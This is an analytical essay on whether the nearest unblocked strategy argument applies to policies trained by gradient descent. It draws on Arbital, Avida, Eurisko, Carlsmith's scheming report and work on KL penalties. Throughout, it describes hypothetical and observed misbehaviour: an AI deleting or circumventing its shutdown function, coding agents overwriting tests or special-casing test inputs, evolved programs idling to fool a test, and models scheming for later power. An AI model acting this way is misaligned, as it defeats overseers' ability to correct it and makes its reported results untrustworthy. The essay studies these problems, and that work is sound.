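# Does the nearest unblocked strategy argument apply to policies trained by gradient descent?

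## The argument as first made about a planner

According to the nearest unblocked strategy argument, if an AI system finds a harmful way to reach its goal and its designers forbid it, the system will tend to switch to the most similar way they did not forbid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to write about AI alignment, made the argument in 2015. His fullest statement of it is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained topics in alignment and mathematics. He had in mind a system that searches through its options and takes the best one. Most AI agents today are neural networks that developers train by reinforcement learning, a process of trial, reward and adjustment, and it is not obvious that the argument applies to them.

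### Planners and policies

An explicit planner picks an action by generating options, predicting the result of each, scoring the results and taking the best-scoring option. A chess program that looks many moves ahead works like this. So does PlaNet, a 2018 agent that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses as an illustration. PlaNet has learned models of the current state of its world, how actions change that state, and how much reward each state brings. At every time step it generates many sequences of actions, uses the models to predict the total reward of each, and refines its plan accordingly. A rule for scoring outcomes is usually called a utility function. A penalty is a number that designers subtract from the score of anything in a category they want to rule out.

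*Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that gives a probability to each possible action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Unlike a planner, a policy doesn't need options, predictions or scores, so a large enough lookup table would count as one.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy from experience so that it collects more reward, a number that the designers assign to behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this works for language models. Developers start from a base model, a network that has learned to predict text. They have it write several answers to each prompt, then score the answers with a second network trained on human preferences or, where the task allows it, with an automatic check. They then adjust the base model's parameters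 to make the tokens in good answers more likely, and repeat. This stage once used fairly little compute, but its share of the compute used for frontier models has been growing. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, it took about 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining the base model.

The usual way to calculate the shift is a policy gradient, which samples behaviour from the policy and makes the samples with above-average reward more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the calculation as the same as for training a model to imitate text, except that each response counts in proportion to its reward. A planner can choose an option it has never tried because it works from predicted results, whereas a policy gradient can directly reinforce only behaviour the policy has already produced. Much of what follows therefore depends on exploration, the range of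 behaviour the policy produces during training.

### Happiness without heroin

Yudkowsky's example starts from an early proposal for making AI safe, which was to give it the goal of human happiness. At first this goes well. The AI organizes files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage, so the programmers improve it and add computing power. Its options now include giving people heroin, which scores very well on happiness, and it starts to plan for that. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 points for any event in the category "the AI administers heroin to humans". Then:

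- The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to administer cocaine. The programmers go through the schedule of prohibited drugs and penalize those too.
- It plans research into a new happiness drug that is on nobody's list. After some work, the programmers manage to penalize forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug.
- It plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin and, once they have penalized that, to pay humans to do it. They widen the category again, trying not to outlaw the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals.
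- It plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalize persuasion.

The AI goes back to taking out the garbage and seems to be working as intended. It keeps getting smarter, until it can stop anyone from editing it. Then it finds that it can alter human brains to make them produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

The problem in this story comes back even under favorable conditions, where the programmers can see the AI's plans before it acts and the AI lets them rewrite its goal. Each penalty lowers the score of one group of plans but leaves in place the goal that made those plans attractive, so the problem can recur without the AI having any special liking for drugs.

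Yudkowsky also states the argument in symbols. On round *i* the AI has preferences Uᵢ, and its best available option is Xᵢ, which the humans consider undesirable. They add a penalty Pᵢ, so the new preferences are Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. The AI settles on something that seems acceptable. Then its range of options expands, and the best option under Uᵢ₊₁ is Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ and differs by the minimum needed to avoid Pᵢ. The humans then have to devise Pᵢ₊₁, and the cycle repeats.

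Suppose heroin scores 90, jokes score 10, and the penalty on heroin is 100. Heroin's score falls to −10, so the AI chooses jokes. Later the AI works out how to get cocaine, which scores 88. The penalty still rules out heroin but does not cover cocaine, so the AI chooses cocaine and the bad behaviour returns. Anyone who tested the system before it had this new option would have found it well behaved.

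This can also happen with goals less crude than happiness. In a companion article, *Patch resistant*, the programmers want a shutdown button, so they write a shutdown function. The AI deletes it because it can achieve more of its goal while running. They penalize deleting or blocking the function, so the AI adds code that reboots it after shutdown. They penalize operating after a shutdown, so it builds a separate agent to carry on the work while it is technically off. The subgoal that keeps returning is staying in operation, which would serve almost any goal the programmers might have chosen.

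### The three preconditions

Yudkowsky does not claim that this happens to every system under every ban. He lists three preconditions:

1. The AI is a consequentialist, meaning that it selects actions for their predicted consequences, or it "is conducting some other search" which, when blocked at X, may happen upon a similar X′ that fits the criterion that originally promoted X.
2. The search takes place over a rich domain, where the space of relevant neighbours around X is too complicated for us to be certain that we have described them all correctly.
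3. Judged by what we value, the AI lacks "an absolute identification of value for the domain", whether because the domain is rich, because value is complex, or both.

*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich if its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and if what we know of its mechanics doesn't let us easily put absolute limits on what can happen there. Tic-tac-toe as a pure game isn't rich. If you forbid the centre square, you can check every other square and be sure that none of them works almost like the centre. A real chess game between two people in a room is rich, however. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win one that include annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, drugging them, and switching pieces while they aren't looking, most of which a rule against bribery would still allow.

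Value is also easy to identify in chess, because a program can have an exact definition of a won position. Its programmers therefore never end up patching one bad move after another. "Poisonous" is much harder to define. It is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated boundary, which a handful of labelled examples won't capture. Yudkowsky thinks that "low-value" is even more complicated, so an instruction such as "do X, but not the weird low-value versions of X" would be much longer if spelled out in full.

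Richness is a fact about the world and incomplete specification is a fact about our descriptions of it, so both apply to a neural network that writes software as much as to a planner. Only the precondition about search depends on how the system arrives at its behaviour. The words "some other search" make that precondition broad enough to include processes with no foresight.

Yudkowsky was aware that reinforcement learning is an awkward case. In Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, he discusses a system that learns to play Pong. It might have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle, and might just repeat whatever won last time. He calls this pseudoconsequentialism. His other example is natural selection, which produced spiders' webs that look as though someone had planned them to catch prey. The likeness to planning depends on the environment staying roughly the same. Natural selection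 did not immediately adjust when humans started using birth control.

A new penalty is a change in the environment. Once a planner's scoring rule includes the penalty, its next calculation accounts for it. The Pong player has to incur the penalty before it can adjust, and it can then replace the old behaviour only with variations it happens to try.

### The argument in five premises

Split into steps, the argument runs:

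1. The forbidden act scored well on the criterion that governs the system's behaviour.
2. Acts similar to it score well for the same reason.
3. The prohibition does not cover all of those similar acts.
4. The system will find one that the prohibition misses.
5. Having found it, the system will adopt it.

For a planner, whether premise 4 holds depends on how widely the planner searches. Premise 5 holds almost automatically, because the planner takes whatever scores best and so adopts the near neighbour unless something harmless scores higher.

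Suppose developers train a policy to write code by rewarding it for passing tests, and it learns to edit the test files so that they always pass. This is a reward hack, meaning behaviour that scores well on the reward without doing the intended task. If the developers then penalize edits to test files, the policy could still write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them. This would be a substitute, because it earns reward in much the same illegitimate way and escapes the penalty.

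Premises 1 to 3 hold for this agent just as they would for a planner, but premises 4 and 5 are doubtful. To find the substitute, the agent has to write such a program during training, because otherwise the policy gradient has nothing to strengthen. To adopt it, the agent has to write it often enough, and earn enough reward from it, for it to become a habit in competition with honest solutions that also earn reward. In the planner, subtracting 100 points from heroin did not change the score of cocaine. Here the same network parameters produce both tricks, so a penalty on editing tests might also make the substitute less likely, or more likely.

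The real-world evidence in Yudkowsky's article does not settle this. He points out that when the law bans a profitable practice, people who expect no trouble if they follow the letter of the law very often switch to a similar practice that barely complies. He concedes that humans obeying the law are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. Humans are also planners, at least when money is at stake, so the example mostly supports the argument as applied to planners, where it least needs support.

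Ngo and colleagues restate the argument for trained networks. They imagine a policy that has learned two goals in training, to be honest and to make as much money as it can, and that can devise and carry out many new ways of making money. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, it will probably class some of those ways as honest when we would not. This extends the argument, because the network has learned the prohibition instead of having it written in by a programmer. But they assume from the start that the policy can generate and pursue new strategies towards a goal, which comes close to assuming premises 4 and 5. They acknowledge that how far existing networks plan towards goals internally is an open question, and they rest their case on the expectation that such planning will become much more extensive.

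The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (excerpted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*) also makes a more general argument for the two doubtful premises. According to this argument, solving hard problems in the real world is all about getting around obstacles and not giving up at the first sign of trouble, and the kind of thinking that finds a clever technical solution is the same kind that finds a way past the programmers' constraints. If that is right, the difference between planners and policies should matter less as policies get better at hard problems. The argument seems plausible for very capable systems in general, but it isn't enough to predict what a particular penalty will do to a particular network halfway through training.

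### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, responded in the comments under Yudkowsky's article. He found the worry basically sensible, but he took it as a reason to reject the whole approach of building AI systems that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal. A system that maximizes X, with an ad hoc penalty to rule out some bad solutions, looked "totally doomed" to him for a wide range of reasons, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build one. He argued that if you want to maximize something you can't explicitly define, you have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. He also suggested a charitable reading of AI researchers who shrug off such problems, which is that they may not expect sophisticated systems to be agents with explicitly represented goals.

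Yudkowsky had trouble finding a point on which he and Christiano sharply disagreed. His best guess was whether relevant advanced agents will "be consequentialists or take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and he took Christiano to think they would not, on the grounds that approval-directed agents are not like that. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that approval-directed agents would turn out to be like that once someone spelled out the architecture. He also said he would edit the article to note that the problem comes from consequentialism or bounded maximizing in a rich domain, where nobody can hardcode values precisely.

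Christiano's alternative was the approval-directed agent. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes a machine, Arthur, that estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no goal in the outside world that a ban could obstruct. But Arthur still maximizes the expected rating, so it is easy to see why Yudkowsky was suspicious. Christiano thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this type without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it.

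Christiano and Yudkowsky had a related argument under another of Christiano's posts on Arbital, which claimed that such agents would be robust to errors. Christiano wrote that even a vague understanding of humans is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Yudkowsky objected, according to Christiano, that the agent might learn a generalization such as "the human approves of whatever maximizes expected utility", with a slightly wrong notion of utility, and act on it with disastrous results. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction about a human, and that the agent ought to be able to notice. Ryan Carey then added a distinction that bears more directly on trained policies. Actions sampled from a known distribution of human actions may well be fine near the "good enough" ones, but optimizing instead brings back the old problems with unforeseen maxima.

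This dispute is still open. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, rejects the training methods that Christiano proposed but tries to save the underlying idea. He sees two unsolved problems. The agent would need a learned stand-in for its overseer, which might differ from the real one, and the overseer's competence would limit what the agent could do. He says he has no plan for solving them.

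Today's agents don't fit either man's description very well. Developers use reinforcement learning with a reward for the task and penalties for known hacks, which is exactly the form that Christiano considered doomed. But the explicit score is part of the training procedure, and the finished network need not represent it. In Carey's terms, a trained language model lies somewhere between sampling and optimizing. It samples its actions from a distribution that began as an imitation of human text and that training has shifted towards higher reward, by an amount that varies between models.

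### What happens after a fix

People sometimes use "nearest unblocked strategy" loosely for any case in which an AI system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their intent, which is usually called specification gaming. In an example from Ngo and colleagues, human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that the claw only appeared to be grasping the ball. This is a reward hack, but it isn't evidence for or against the argument here, because nobody had yet forbidden anything. The relevant evidence would be whether, after the trainers penalized that trick and continued training, the policy learned to grasp the ball or found another way of appearing to.

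So even a long list of reward hacks is weak evidence. A useful experiment needs a hack, a fix, and a record of what the policy learned next. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built this sequence into training by turning each loophole their model exploited into a new rule and giving zero reward to any plan that broke one. Ideally, an experiment would also include a comparison with training without the fix, because a policy that picks up a second hack after losing the first might have picked it up anyway.

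Yudkowsky's conclusion follows almost directly from the description of a planner that works in a rich domain with an incomplete list of bans. Whether it also holds for a trained policy is an empirical question, which depends on whether training becomes more or less likely to produce similar reward hacks when developers penalize one hack and miss the others.

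## Searches without foresight that got round a ban

Yudkowsky's precondition about search covers processes with no foresight, and digital evolution is the easiest one to examine. Researchers breed computer programs whose copies contain random changes, and some programs leave more descendants than others. The researcher usually decides which ones by writing a fitness function, a score such as how far a simulated robot walks before it falls. Nothing in the process predicts what a change will do. If banning one behaviour still leads to a close substitute, then the argument can apply to a search that doesn't plan ahead.

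### Ofria's digital organisms

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, got such a result by accident while working with Avida, a system whose "organisms" are short programs that copy themselves. A copy sometimes contains a mutation, which is a random change to its instructions. Avida also gives the organisms numbers and runs an organism faster if it performs certain tasks with them, such as adding two together. Organisms that run faster also copy themselves faster and so become more common, which means Avida needs no separate fitness function.

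Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations. Improvements in copying speed would have muddied the results, so he tried to prevent them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe what happened:

1. Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then started to rise.
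2. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test missed their real speed. He changed the test to use the same random distribution of inputs as the normal environment.
3. This helped, but speeds kept rising. The organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could then benefit from the task outside it.
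4. Ofria tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and eliminated, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked.

An earlier account in the magazine Discover (2005) differs on one detail. In that version, the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, which would have lost them their speed bonus. Either behaviour would have hidden the improvement.

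This doesn't require any organism to have a model of the test, even though it looks like deception. A likely route has two steps. First, a mutation makes an organism idle when it receives the test inputs. The mutation adds no speed, so the organism passes. Later, one of its descendants gets a mutation that speeds up copying on ordinary inputs, and the test doesn't detect the improvement because the descendant still idles on the test inputs. Other lineages lose every such improvement as soon as it appears, so the descendants of the idler take over.

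Ofria wanted to ban faster copying, but his first ban covered only one particular set of inputs, and the organisms evolved to copy faster on the others. After his first fix, the ban covered faster copying in a single random trial, and the organisms evolved to copy faster only some of the time. Both new behaviours differ from the forbidden one by about the minimum needed to escape the ban, as in Yudkowsky's formula.

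The last fix worked because it directly measured what Ofria cared about, which was copying speed in the normal environment. The programmers in the heroin story keep listing drugs because they have no such measure of what they value. Developers who train a model to write code have a partial measure, because they can check whether a program passes its tests, but it is often harder to measure whether the program solves the problem.

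Ofria's case is also unusually good evidence that the ban caused the substitute, because idling on the test inputs would have brought no advantage without a test that deleted fast mutants. In most such cases, the second exploit might have turned up anyway. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert that found two unrelated bugs. One let it score points without losing a life by luring an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The other made the platforms blink and raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Nobody had banned either trick. If someone had fixed the first bug before the second appeared, the second would have looked like a response to the fix.

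### Eurisko and the wargame

The other well-known case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University. A commenter offered it as a real-world example under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post about how an AI might learn the general point behind a series of bans. The bans Eurisko got round were changes to the rules of a game.

Players of the game, a naval contest within the science fiction game Traveller, had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, so nobody could check every design. He entered 146 concepts by hand, along with a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko then changed designs, simulated battles between them and used the results to form new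 rules of thumb. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that it simulated about 10,000 battles before the first tournament.

The fleet that won in 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Eurisko also exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next power of ten below its size, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough. Another ship was so small and agile that normal enemy ships couldn't hit it. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would then effectively start again.

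The organizers changed the rules to remove these exploits. They prohibited repairs, for example, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. For 1982, Eurisko produced a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armour, and Lenat won again. Many of the old designs were illegal or useless, but some of the general rules of thumb still worked, such as choosing a nearly, but not quite, extreme design. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers had announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, and that in the first year this would not have been enough time to find a winning fleet.

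This is weaker evidence than Ofria's case, for several reasons:

- **Eurisko had some foresight.** It generated designs, simulated the results and kept the winners, which is close to what an explicit planner does. Its mutations were random only at first. Later, its rules of thumb steered them.
- **It had a human partner.** Lenat went through the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, and thought that neither could have won alone.
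- **The second fleet wasn't very close to the first.** Fast ships without armour are almost the opposite of slow ships with heavy armour. The case shows that a search can find new exploits after a ban, but not that it finds the nearest one.

Lenat is also the source for nearly all the details.

The same paper describes a less famous episode that is closer to a reward hack. Eurisko gave each of its rules of thumb a worth of up to 1,000, partly for discovering useful ideas. One new rule, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat found that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This general type of cheating was particularly hard for him to prevent, because the rules could modify Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he wrote. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't change it, which, like Ofria's last fix,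 dealt with a whole class of exploits at once.

### How often a fix leads to another exploit

Lehman and colleagues collected other cases in which researchers fixed an exploit and carried on. Some led to another exploit and some didn't:

| Goal | First exploit | Fix | What evolved next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures that jump high | A tall body that stood still | Score the height reached by the block that started lowest | A tall pole that flipped its foot into the air without jumping |
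| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | All the atoms at a single point | Change the physics model to prevent this | Arrangements that broke another physical law |
| Game robots that get past walls | A wiggle that carried them up the wall | Repair the bug in the game engine | Walking around the wall |
| Creatures that swim or jump | Movements that drew free energy from errors in the simulator | Repair the simulator | Many physically realistic ways of moving |

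The jumping creatures fit the argument especially well. The researcher, Peter Krcah, had been measuring the height of the creature's centre of gravity, so a tall tower could score well without moving. His new measure ruled out the motionless tower but still favoured tall bodies, and another tall body evolved.

These stories can't show how often a fix leads to a substitute. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and chose a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. Researchers who fixed a bug and then got the intended behavior usually had no story to submit. Published papers don't solve the problem, because by convention they report the final successful experiment and omit the failed attempts before it. The collection can show that blind selection sometimes produces substitutes, but more anecdotes would add little evidence about how often it does.

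Estimating a rate requires repeating the run and counting the failures too. The Avida researchers did this for a different question, whether evolution could produce "equals", a complicated operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit. The shortest program for it that Ofria could write had 19 lines, and Discover puts the odds of random mutation alone producing that program at about one in a thousand trillion trillion. "Equals" evolved in 23 of 50 runs of 16,000 generations each. When the researchers stopped rewarding simpler operations, it never evolved. When they limited the supply of numbers, so that several types of organism could coexist, it evolved in all 50 runs and took a fifth of the time.

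None of these runs involved a ban, but they suggest when a blind search will find a substitute. It has a good chance if the intermediate steps are also beneficial. If the substitute needs many changes that bring no benefit until the last one is in place, the search probably won't find it, whereas a planner could work it out in advance and go straight to it. Not every step has to be an improvement, though. Lehman and colleagues note that some of the successful lineages passed through harmful mutations, two of which halved the organism's fitness.

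### Evolution compared with training a policy

Policy gradient training shares the main features of these cases. The policy's behaviour varies, training favours whatever scores well, and in a rich domain many behaviours close to a forbidden one will also score well. So training could in principle produce a substitute for the forbidden behaviour that nobody planned, not even the policy. But training also differs from these cases in several ways that affect how likely this is.

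Evolution works on a population, so a rare variant can survive in one organism and its descendants can later take over. Discover describes billions of organisms running on a cluster of 200 computers. Developers usually train a single network, in which a rare trick exists only as a small probability. If training lowers that probability far enough before the trick is sampled, the trick disappears in practice.

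Variation also comes from a different source. Mutations hit an Avida organism's instructions whatever the organism currently does, so new behaviour keeps appearing even after the population has settled on one approach. A policy samples its behaviour from its own probabilities, so it stops trying other approaches once it puts nearly all the probability on one. Evolution can lose variation in a similar way. Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, it fell to zero because most mutations are harmful in the short run, and this prevented long-term adaptation.

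On the other hand, most random changes to a program break it. In another of Lenat's experiments, simulated animals made almost no progress when their mutations were random and rapid progress when rules of thumb guided them. A language model that already writes working code makes far fewer broken attempts. This matters because each attempt takes much more computation. An Avida organism is a few dozen instructions long, while a large network may have to generate thousands of tokens to produce one answer.

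The biggest difference between these searches and gradient descent is in what a penalty changes. When Ofria's system deleted a fast mutant, the code of every other organism did not change. In a network, behaviours share parameters, so a penalty on one trick can change the odds of a substitute before the network has tried it.

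## What "nearest" means for a planner and for a trained policy

The "nearest" in nearest unblocked strategy could mean at least three different things:

- Two behaviours are near in effects if they bring about much the same results. Cocaine is near heroin in this sense.
- A behaviour is near in probability if the policy already produces it fairly often.
- A behaviour is near in weights if a small change to the network's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) would make the policy produce it reliably.

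Yudkowsky meant nearest in effect. Policy gradient training instead depends on how likely the policy already is to try a behaviour and how much its weights must change to make that behaviour common. If a behaviour is banned, training will tend to produce a substitute with similar effects only if the policy already does it or could easily learn to. Overwriting a test file, for example, has almost the same effect as tampering with the program that runs the tests, but a model might overwrite the file once in a thousand attempts and hardly ever touch the program.

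### A planner takes the next-best option

Consider again a model that developers reward for writing code that passes tests. Suppose it has five options on some problem, with these made-up numbers:

| Option | Base probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| A: overwrite the tests | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| B: special-case the visible tests | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| C: a rare trick | 0.000001 | 0.99 |
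| Failure | 0.089 (the remainder) | 0 |

The base probability is how often the base model would choose the option. Option B, the program that recognizes test inputs, earns less than A because it fails any hidden tests.

An explicit planner that knows the rewards chooses A. If the developers penalize A so that it scores −1, the planner chooses C, and if they then penalize C, it chooses B. It chooses honest work only after they have penalized every other strategy that scores above 0.3. The base probabilities don't affect these choices.

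Similarity makes no difference to the planner either. It would choose C whether C was a slight variation on overwriting the tests or something completely unrelated, because C scores 0.99. Arbital says only that the next-best thing "may be" the one most similar to whatever the designers blocked. The planner's next choice will be a near one only if similar acts have similar value, which is premise 2 of the argument. That premise is plausible for drugs, because heroin scored well through its effect on the brain and cocaine has a similar effect. It was less true of Eurisko's two winning fleets, which were near opposites.

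Yudkowsky also gives an example in which the similarity comes from a flaw in the planner. A very early chess program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board because of some flaw in how it evaluates that edge. If its programmers forbid the move, the program might well start moving its queen to the left edge, because its evaluation of the left edge probably has the same flaw.

### Training favours what the policy already does

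A policy gradient pushes the policy towards an option in proportion to how often the policy chooses it, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. In the example, once A scores −1, the base model's average reward is about 0.276. The initial push towards honest attempts is therefore 0.90 × 0.024, or about 0.022, compared with about 0.004 for B and less than a millionth for C. Training initially pushes the policy towards honest attempts about five times as strongly as towards B and 30,000 times as strongly as towards C, even though a planner would rank the three in the opposite order.

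This doesn't last, because honest attempts earn only 0.3. Once failures become rare and B becomes more common, the average reward rises above 0.3. Training then starts to weaken honest attempts too, but C still has to start from one in a million.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a mathematical basis for this tendency towards the familiar. It proves that when many policies could solve a task perfectly and the reward is either 0 or 1, policy gradient training converges, under some technical conditions, to the perfect policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting point. This happens without any explicit penalty for moving away. KL divergence compares two policies by what they do. To calculate it, you sample behaviour from the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each sample is under the new policy than under the old one, and average the results.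 The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and large if the new policy often does things that the old one rarely did.

Training on a 0-or-1 reward amounts to throwing away the failures and keeping the successes. If one kind of success was ten times as common as another before training, it is still ten times as common afterwards.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model that learned mathematics, science questions and tool use, and on a robot policy that learned to pick up a can. At the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning had moved the policy much less than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates outside examples. They then compared four training methods on the science questions. Methods that trained on the model's own answers, with or without a penalty for wrong ones, stayed closer to the base model than methods that trained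 on outside answers. So sampling the policy's own behaviour seems to keep it close to where it started.

For reward hacking, this favors honest programs on easy problems and hacks on hard ones. Suppose instead that a program earns 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, that A is banned, and that 30% of honest programs pass, along with 70% of those that use B and 99% of those that use C. The closest perfect policy is then 97.5% honest, because most of the programs that passed were honest. On a harder problem, where only one honest program in a thousand passes, the closest perfect policy is 89% B. Special-casing (B) has such a large share because honest successes are rare, and its share would be the same if it had nothing in common with overwriting the tests (A).

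The calculation assumes that a network can learn to write the honest programs that pass and none of those that fail. In practice that means getting better at programming, which may take much more training than learning to special-case.

### A short change in the weights

How easily a network learns a behaviour depends partly on its current weights. Gradient descent changes the network in many small steps, each in the direction that most improves its score, so a behaviour that needs only a small adjustment is more likely to be learned than one that needs extensive changes.

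Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers an argument of this type about deception, which he calls the "nearest max-reward goal" story. A schemer, in his terms, is a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. The story goes:

1. By the time a model understands that it is in training, it probably has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward.
2. It also knows enough about the training process to aim for high reward deliberately, if it had some reason to.
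3. The easiest way for gradient descent to get it to the maximum is to give it a goal that provides such a reason, which makes it a schemer.
4. So gradient descent makes it a schemer.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. The main reason to believe that step is that a huge variety of long-term goals would motivate scheming, so one of them is probably close to whatever goal the model already has. For example, if a model cares about getting gold coins during the current task, removing the time limit from that goal might be enough to motivate scheming.

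Carlsmith has several doubts about this. One is that gradient descent moves in small steps that each have to improve the reward, and a goal with a slightly longer time horizon may bring no benefit. He compares it to making a tiny change to the synapses of someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and hoping he'll then care about the distant future. But he doesn't think this rules the story out, because intuitions about what small steps can reach in a space with so many dimensions are unreliable. For example, people have found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve.

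He also points out that other goals may be just as close. Training has been pushing the model towards the intended goal all along, so a model that has learned to collect round gold things may need only a small correction to collect gold coins. On the other hand, there are many more schemer-like goals. If there are ten Mexican restaurants within ten miles of your house and a hundred Chinese ones, the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. (This works less well if all the Chinese restaurants are in the same distant neighbourhood, as they might be if every schemer-like goal needs the same difficult change to the model's time horizon.)

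Carlsmith's remaining doubt is that models may not have a separate goal that training can swap. If a model's behaviour comes from many interconnected habits and rules of thumb that all concern the task at hand, training would have to redirect all of them to turn the model into a schemer. He ends up with "some substantive additional worry" about schemers, but he doesn't consider the argument decisive.

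Penalizing a reward hack creates a similar situation. If the policy was earning the maximum reward by overwriting tests, the penalty removes that reward, and gradient descent then moves towards whatever most easily restores it. Carlsmith's point about jumping applies much less here, at least for a trick that the policy already uses occasionally. Raising the probability of special-casing from 1% to 2% immediately brings in more reward, so training can increase it gradually. His point about competition from other goals still applies well, because honest programming may also be close to what the policy already does.

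However, he defines "nearest" as the modification that gradient descent will in fact make, or roughly the direction of the steepest gradient. Training then takes the nearest option by definition, so you can't use nearness to predict what training will do. To make a prediction, you need a separate measure of nearness, and the obvious candidate is the size of the change in the weights.

The size of the weight change is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a language model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 76% to 91% while training only 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes. Those numbers control fixed adjustments throughout the network, so the change contains little information but is spread widely. In a small experiment with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues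 tried to predict how much a network would forget about an earlier task. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation, while three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%.

In one case the two measures of distance disagree. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes a chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model learned to give such advice, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects produced a model that gave bad advice only on medicine. The generally misaligned model fitted the medical examples better and needed a smaller change in the weights. Yet its behaviour moved about twice as far from the original model's as the narrow model's did, measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions. When training continued from the narrow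 model without the penalty, the model became generally misaligned.

This was supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the original behaviour, so it might have gone differently. But the result shows that a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. People are also bad at guessing which changes in behaviour need only a small change in the weights. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, the conference version of this work, reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict that training on narrow harmful data would have such broad effects.

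### The best policy under a KL penalty

Nearness in probability is much easier to handle, because developers can write it into the objective. They subtract a KL penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the base model. The optimal policy then has an exact formula.

Write p(y) for the base model's probability of an output y, q(y) for the trained policy's probability, r(y) for the reward and b for the strength of the penalty. The objective is to maximize

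Σ q(y) r(y) − b Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)),

where the first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the base model. The probabilities q(y) must add up to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the answer. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective, so the gain from a little more probability must be the same for every output. Differentiating with respect to q(y) gives that gain:

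r(y) − b [ln(q(y)/p(y)) + 1] = a constant.

Rearranging gives

ln q(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/b + another constant,

and therefore

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

You take the base model's probability for each output, multiply it by exp(r/b), and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which outputs are good. Only the ratio of reward to b matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving b.

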